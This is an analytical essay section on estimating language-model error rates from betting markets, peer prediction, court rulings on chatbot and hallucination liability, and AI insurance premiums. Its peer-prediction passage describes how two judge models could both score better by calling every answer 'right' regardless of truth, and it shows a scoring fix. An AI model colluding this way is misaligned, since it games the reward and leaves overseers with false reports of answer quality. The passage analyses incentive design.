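Markets can also cover claims that are already true or false. In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Robin Hanson proposed betting on open scientific questions. Models could similarly bet on a claim in another model's answer. Todasco's pilot tested a simple version with play money, and the payment rule by Luo, Pennock and Wang could give each trader a reason to vary its stake. But someone has to establish whether the claim is true to settle the bets, and a developer who has already checked it doesn't need a market to estimate its probability.

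Random checks would reduce this cost. The developer could let models bet on every claim, check a random 2% of the claims, and refund the bets on the rest. A model's best bet would be the same as if the developer checked every claim, since a refunded bet neither gains nor loses money. But average winnings would be a fiftieth as large, so the stakes would have to be 50 times as large to provide the same reward for careful work.

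Peer prediction scores each report against another report, without checking either against the truth. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and two other models independently judge each answer "right" or "wrong" with 80% accuracy. If the first model's judgment is "right", the second's has a 74% chance of being "right" too. If the first's is "wrong", that chance falls to 42%. The scorer converts the first model's report into the corresponding forecast, 74% or 42%, that the second will report "right", then uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with the second model's actual report.

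A judge that believes an answer is wrong then has an average penalty of 0.244 for an honest report and 0.347 for a false one. Each judge therefore does best by reporting honestly if the other does. But if both call every answer "right", their penalty is only 0.067, against an average of 0.211 when both are honest.

A different score can remove this reward for empty agreement by adding a point when the judges agree about the same answer and subtracting one when their reports on two different answers match. Judges that always report "right" score zero, while those that report honestly average 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15.

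Neither score can detect a mistake that both judges share. If two models learned from similar text, both may accept Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of an award that went to Michio Sugeno, and both would be rewarded for agreeing. Catching that error requires at least an occasional check against the facts.

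## Real losses: liability and insurance for false answers

A company whose chatbot misleads a customer may have to pay compensation, and it may buy insurance against that. These payouts and premiums, like market prices, come from people with real money at risk, whereas a language model loses nothing when it loses a fictional stake. The amounts can measure confidence in an answer only if they depend on how likely it is to be false, and court awards mostly depend on other things.

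### A refund promised by a chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a refund.

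Moffatt won *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

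Moffatt had to show that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. A chatbot's error rate could help settle this, but the tribunal decided the case without one. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages appear to be $20 too low, because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each. They were based on the difference between two fares, so they would have been the same however often the chatbot gave wrong answers.

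### An AI summary as Google's own statement

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google in May over an AI Overview, a summary shown with search results. The summary had associated a publishing house and its subsidiary with subscription traps and other dubious practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention either publisher. Fan and colleagues often found this kind of unsupported citation in their tests.

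The court issued an interim injunction against most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not rule on damages. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary contained its own conclusions and claims that were not in any of the linked pages. Under the German rule the court applied, the publishers didn't have to prove Google was at fault.

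Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it, and that the summary gave no indication it might be unreliable. The ruling doesn't settle whether a visible warning would have changed the result. Security Management reports that the decision isn't final and that Google will appeal.

### Lawyers who didn't check

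Lawyers must check what they file, unlike Moffatt and Google's users, who did not have to check the answer. AEI, an American think tank, quotes *Farris*, a 2026 opinion in which an appeals court held that this duty applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

The best-known penalty is the $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT invented. When challenged, they stood by the citations and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also generated.

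Later penalties vary widely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes several of them, and the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) covers *Flycatcher*, a trademark case:

| Case | Penalty or award | Conduct that the court criticised |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 | Misleading the court about the invented cases |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | $2,500 | Not being forthcoming about the errors |
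| *Lnu v. Blanche* | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Not disclosing the use of AI when correcting the filing |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | $110,204 | Deleting the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they supported |
| *Flycatcher* | $38,878 in fees and costs; the client lost by default | Filing more false citations after a warning |

The amounts depend heavily on how the lawyers responded once the errors were noticed, so they are a poor measure of how often a model invents a case. In *Flycatcher*, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

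Penalties give lawyers a reason to check citations. Suppose checking a citation costs $25 of a lawyer's time, and a fake one has an even chance of leading to a $3,000 penalty. Checking is worthwhile if the citation has more than a 1.7% chance of being fake. But a lawyer's decision to check would show only whether the lawyer thought the chance of a fake was above 1.7%, and nobody knows the real chance of being caught.

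### What the case tracker counts

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 in late November. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases.

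Not every case on Charlotin's list led to a penalty. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases in October, including 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases were marked as having a professional sanction. Among the 158 lawyers' cases that recorded a sum of money, the median was $3,000, but these sums include legal fees as well as fines.

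Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. More careful checking by lawyers could also have contributed, and the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the list, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Researchers can calculate one from tests, where they know how many answers they checked. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

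The list is more useful for showing what kinds of error reach the courts. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), of 3,609 errors analysed, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Checking only that a case exists would miss nearly half of these errors.

### How a policy against model error works

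A company can pass some of the cost of false answers to an insurer. Munich Re, a German insurer and reinsurer, began offering AI insurance in 2018 and now sells it as aiSure. It lists hallucination among the risks of AI and describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses. Armilla, based in Toronto, sells policies against AI failures, and Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's of London, underwrites them.

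A typical policy involves four steps:

1. The insurer tests the system. Munich Re told Computer Weekly that it needs the customer's cooperation to estimate how likely a model is to underperform, and how badly.
2. The insurer and the customer agree on a level of performance. Mosaic, an insurer that works with aiSure, told The Royal Gazette that it sets this level separately for each risk, based on the model and on what the seller has guaranteed to its own customer.
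3. The insurer sets a premium, which is higher if the tests suggest a greater risk. AIUC, a start-up that Fortune (2025) describes, also bases its prices on how safe a system is, which gives the buyer a reason to improve it.
4. The insurer pays if performance falls below the agreed level. Mosaic's policy covers up to €15 million and pays when a system misses its accuracy target.

An insurance policy may not pay out for a single false answer. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot that was right 95% of the time at first and later only 85%. The policy could cover losses from that decline, but the original 5% error rate was already expected.

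Someone still has to measure how often the system is wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 100 answers and the insurer pays if more than ten are false. If the chatbot is still right 95% of the time, about 1% of such audits would trigger a payment by chance. If its accuracy had fallen to 85%, about 10% of audits would fail to trigger one. Checking more answers would reduce both risks but cost more.

A chatbot's accuracy can also change after testing (Casualty Actuarial Society slides, 2023). Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of common questions and 80% of rare ones correctly. If 10% of questions are rare, its overall accuracy is 96.2%. If that share rises to half, accuracy falls to 89%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The right answers can change too, for example when an airline adopts a new refund rule.

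Some policies cover individual errors even if average performance hasn't fallen. Munich Re describes a bank that uses AI to value homes before lending. The insurer covers the loss if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer wouldn't have made. The premium for such a policy depends more directly on individual errors, but only on those that a person would have avoided.

### What a premium implies

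Suppose a company insures a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a year, and the policy pays every valid claim from a misled customer. The premium is $80,000. If the insurer keeps 40% for its costs, its profit and the risk of a bad year, it expects to pay out $48,000. At $800 per claim, close to the total that Air Canada had to pay, that is 60 claims, or 0.06% of all answers. The general formula is

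claims per answer = premium × (1 − m) / (answers × cost per claim)

where m is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps. An outsider who sees only the premium and the number of answers has to guess m and the cost of a claim:

| Share kept by insurer | Cost per claim | Expected claims | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400 | 160 | 0.16% |
| 20% | $800 | 80 | 0.08% |
| 40% | $800 | 60 | 0.06% |
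| 60% | $800 | 40 | 0.04% |
| 60% | $1,600 | 20 | 0.02% |

The same premium is therefore consistent with claim rates that differ by a factor of eight. The share of false answers is even less certain, because most customers may not notice an error or may not think a claim is worth the effort. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for more than a year. A rate of 60 claims per 100,000 answers would mean that 0.6% of answers are false if one false answer in ten leads to a claim, or 3% if only one in 50 does.

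The insurer's share also depends on whether errors occur together. If the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated, the number of claims will usually be within about 15 of the expected 60. But a chatbot that has a refund rule wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks. If there is a 10% chance of one such mistake and it would cause 600 claims, the insurer still expects 60 on average but has to be ready to pay $480,000, so it will probably charge more.

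A premium for a policy that pays only when accuracy falls is even harder to interpret. Suppose the insurer pays $1 million if accuracy over the year drops below 90%, charges $50,000 and keeps 40% of that. It then expects to pay $30,000, which implies a 3% chance of having to pay. If accuracy is normally distributed, a system that averages 91% with a standard deviation of about 0.53 percentage points has the same chance of falling below 90% as one that averages 95% with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The premium reflects the risk of a decline, so a buyer can't use it to tell which system gives fewer false answers.

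### Systems that insurers won't cover

Some AI systems have no premium because insurers won't cover them. In a news report on Armilla's site, the insurer Chaucer said it would refuse some systems. A refusal could mean that a system makes too many errors, or that the insurer can't estimate how many it will make. Premiums for the systems that insurers accept may therefore make AI in general look more reliable than it is.

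Ordinary technology policies may also leave gaps. In the same report, a broker at Lockton said these policies wouldn't normally cover errors that arise as an AI system adapts. Armilla, which has a commercial interest because it sells an alternative, warns that insurers may add AI exclusions to older policies. If they do, companies will have fewer insurance prices from which to infer an error rate.

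### One price for every answer

Suppose an insurer correctly estimates that 3% of a chatbot's answers will be false over the next year. A user who relied on this estimate would have 97% confidence in every answer. Like any constant confidence that matches the overall accuracy, this confidence would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of only 0.5. The insurer also sets the premium before the chatbot has given any of these answers.

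Separate premiums for different kinds of question would help somewhat. If half the questions to an airline's chatbot are about check-in, with 1% of answers false, and half are about refunds, with 5% false, using these two rates to predict which answers are false would give an AUROC of about 0.67, but the rates wouldn't distinguish a right answer about refunds from a wrong one.

In principle, an insurer could price insurance for each answer. If an answer has a 2% chance of being false and a false answer would cost $800, the expected loss is $16. An insurer that keeps 40% of the premium would charge about $27. But to quote that price, it would need to know this particular answer's chance of being false.
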